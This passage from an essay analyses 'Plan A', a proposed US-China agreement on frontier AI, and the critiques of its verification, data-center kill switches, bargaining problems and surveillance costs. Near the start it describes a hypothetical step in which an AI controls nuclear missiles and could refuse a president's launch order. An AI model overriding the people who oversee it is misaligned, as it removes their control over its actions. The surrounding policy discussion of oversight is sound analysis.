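Until about 2040 the plan also has no runaway enforcer, because people decide when to use the switches. A hacker or a faulty switch could still shut down much of an economy, and a frightened leader could do it on purpose. Alexander also describes a later step, outside the plan's four principles, in which people hand AI what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government once they are very certain that AI systems share human values. A president would still set policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them. This step would bring back both the fear of a runaway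 enforcer and the fear of permanence, and how well it worked would depend on whether people were right to be so certain.

### Whether there is a bargain to enforce

Friedman's main objection is that governments able to monitor each other may still not find terms they both accept. Both may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Sharing algorithms and letting Chinese companies catch up might persuade Beijing, but would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better monitoring cannot settle these disagreements, because it does not change what either side would receive.

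A simple example shows when Friedman is right. Suppose AI could bring the two countries 100 units of benefit, and a race would destroy 15 of them. If both expect a race to leave the United States with 60 units and China with 25, both are better off with any split that gives each country more than that. But if the United States expects 70 from a race and China expects 40, the total is 110, and no split of 100 can give both countries what they expect. Kokotajlo describes roughly this second case. American leaders are confident because they are ahead, and Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side.

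Kokotajlo expects events to change these beliefs. China may conclude that it cannot catch up, and accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face may frighten both governments. The United States and the Soviet Union went from hostility to alliance within months in 1941. In about 100 games that the group ran with volunteers playing governments and companies, the United States and China often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late. Most of the games began without a deal, and the players' choices are weak evidence of what real leaders would do.

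Friedman doubts this "awakening" because Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry that the Party controls. The plan also requires each country to do something the other does better. The American president would have to direct private companies as quickly as Beijing can, although Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. China would have to open its research to outsiders, which its government is poorly suited to do.

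#### A deal without a procedure

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan specifies how governments would see each other's work and how they could ruin each other's data centers, but not how they would settle disagreements without going that far. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over. The essay compares this one to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" because it leaves the US president and Xi to threaten each other whenever a difficult case comes up.

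A government would also be trading an uncertain danger for a definite one. China might depend less on AI chips than the United States does and decide that destroying both countries' computers would leave it ahead. Chinese leaders might worry that an erratic American president would use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI.

The team behind the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. They think openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even without one. That may be right, but it does not explain why a government would sign. The graded responses described earlier, beginning with an automatic pause, could provide part of the reason by giving leaders options between a telephone call and destruction.

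Friedman also warns that vulnerable data centers might encourage an early attack. Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas a data center in Mongolia cannot be hidden. Sabotage or seizure during a false alarm is a real danger, but the comparison is incomplete because the attacker would still face retaliation. If its computers in Canada were destroyed, China could still withhold codes or send troops into Mongolia.

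#### People still have to read the evidence

Even perfect records would need interpretation. Someone has to decide whether a gap in the chip count is a clerical error or part of a secret project, and whether a company's argument that its model is safe is sound. Mutual vulnerability discourages deliberate cheating, but it does not stop an official from interpreting unclear evidence in whatever way is convenient. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree for months about whether a new training method is dangerous.

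Kokotajlo agrees that this is the most likely way for the plan to fail. Regulators would mistakenly approve a dangerous system, probably in the first years, when they had the least experience. Public logs should help because outsiders could challenge a bad decision. They would help less if the outsiders also disagreed, and nobody has a test that could settle the argument.

The interview puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent, while Friedman quotes 3 to 15 percent from individual authors. Friedman also cites the group's estimate of about a 48 percent chance that the deal would break down or be badly weakened in its first decade. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

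### Whether China would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view of China's motives in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China favors AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China would also gain from slowing everyone else, they argue, because it is behind.

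They add that inspectors cannot check AI the way they count missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help design a protein with no visible change. They propose that the United States deny chips, software and expertise to China without any treaty. As evidence of how easily China gets around controls, they cite a Singapore case over servers with restricted chips and at least eleven Chinese organizations that sought such chips through cloud services.

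These cases show that export controls leak when no inspector can enter China. They are weaker evidence about an agreement that puts inspectors inside Chinese data centers, and Plan A already assumes that both sides will hide as much as they can. The example of the legal brief is a good objection to a treaty that regulates every use of AI, but a much weaker one to limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks. Kokotajlo sees a different danger in smuggling, which is that if Beijing does not know where its own chips are, it could not prove its compliance even if it wanted to.

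In Plan A's best historical example, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but did not enforce it effectively. The plan could fail in the same way, because it covers detection in far more detail than the decision to respond.

The critics also disagree about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg expect it to sign eagerly and cheat. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see any need to sign, since the United States leads in AI models by only about eight months and China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. Public statements do not settle which view is right.

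On 24 November 2026, twelve researchers, several of them Chinese, published a more moderate assessment of verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that the two countries could cooperate more if each could check the other's safety commitments. Negotiators would first have to turn broad goals into testable claims. They could then combine oversight, proof, and checks built into infrastructure. Some of the available methods are more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and companies. This assessment contradicts the view that verification is almost impossible, but it does not support Plan A's schedule.

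### The surveillance objection

Governments might accept a deal that their citizens should fear. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that monitoring devices could give governments access to nearly everything people ask an AI. The plan promises some users a service that keeps no record of their requests, but it would limit the fully private version to computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while allowing a million times as much for services without that protection. The plan would also ban new open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

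Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the chip rules resemble American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections, while ordinary people would notice little. Nobody would need a license for a laptop, because training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and personal computers. Alexander also lists chip controls that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026, including identity checks on buyers and their customers, and remarks that hardly anyone called them tyranny.

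This answers the fear that tracking chips requires watching everyone who owns a computer. But a government that can inspect data centers could later drop the privacy rules that protect what passes through them. Alexander admits that banning open-weight models is a real loss of freedom. The team behind the plan said the design would still work without that ban and with a much larger private share, so governments could make those changes before signing and remove the worst of the problem.

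### What the two governments have said and agreed

In 2025, official American policy was to win the AI race. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. In May, the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on chip exports, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. In July, the White House released an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

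The US government became more willing to restrict AI at home in 2026. According to Alexander, it banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable because people might use it for hacking and terrorism, then let the company release it again with extra safeguards. Kokotajlo finds this encouraging because officials who had opposed almost all AI regulation changed their position very quickly. But restricting one American product is a much smaller step than admitting Chinese inspectors.

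China's official language is more favorable to international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules in Beijing's favor. Friedman notes that official policy pairs support for AI safety with national sovereignty and technological self-reliance, which would be hard to reconcile with foreign audits. China does have experience controlling its own companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI regulations, which require models to be registered and tested, as the most extensive and detailed in the world.

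The two governments have agreed on very little. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but set up no way to verify it. The governments also have a dialogue on AI. By December 2026 neither had accepted inspections of its data centers or given the other a way to switch them off.

Proposals from outside government go further. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A report from the think tank IFP recommends using the existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Friedman would start with advance notifications, crisis hotlines and limited access to declared civilian data centers, and treat Plan A as a distant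 possibility.

Kokotajlo has moved partway toward that view and now wishes the scenario had begun with domestic American regulation. Washington could, for example, require AI companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training, then ask China to match the rule. Kokotajlo estimates that this would slow progress by a quarter to a half. It would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies copy much of what American ones discover. The United States could start before the two governments had agreed on any inspections.
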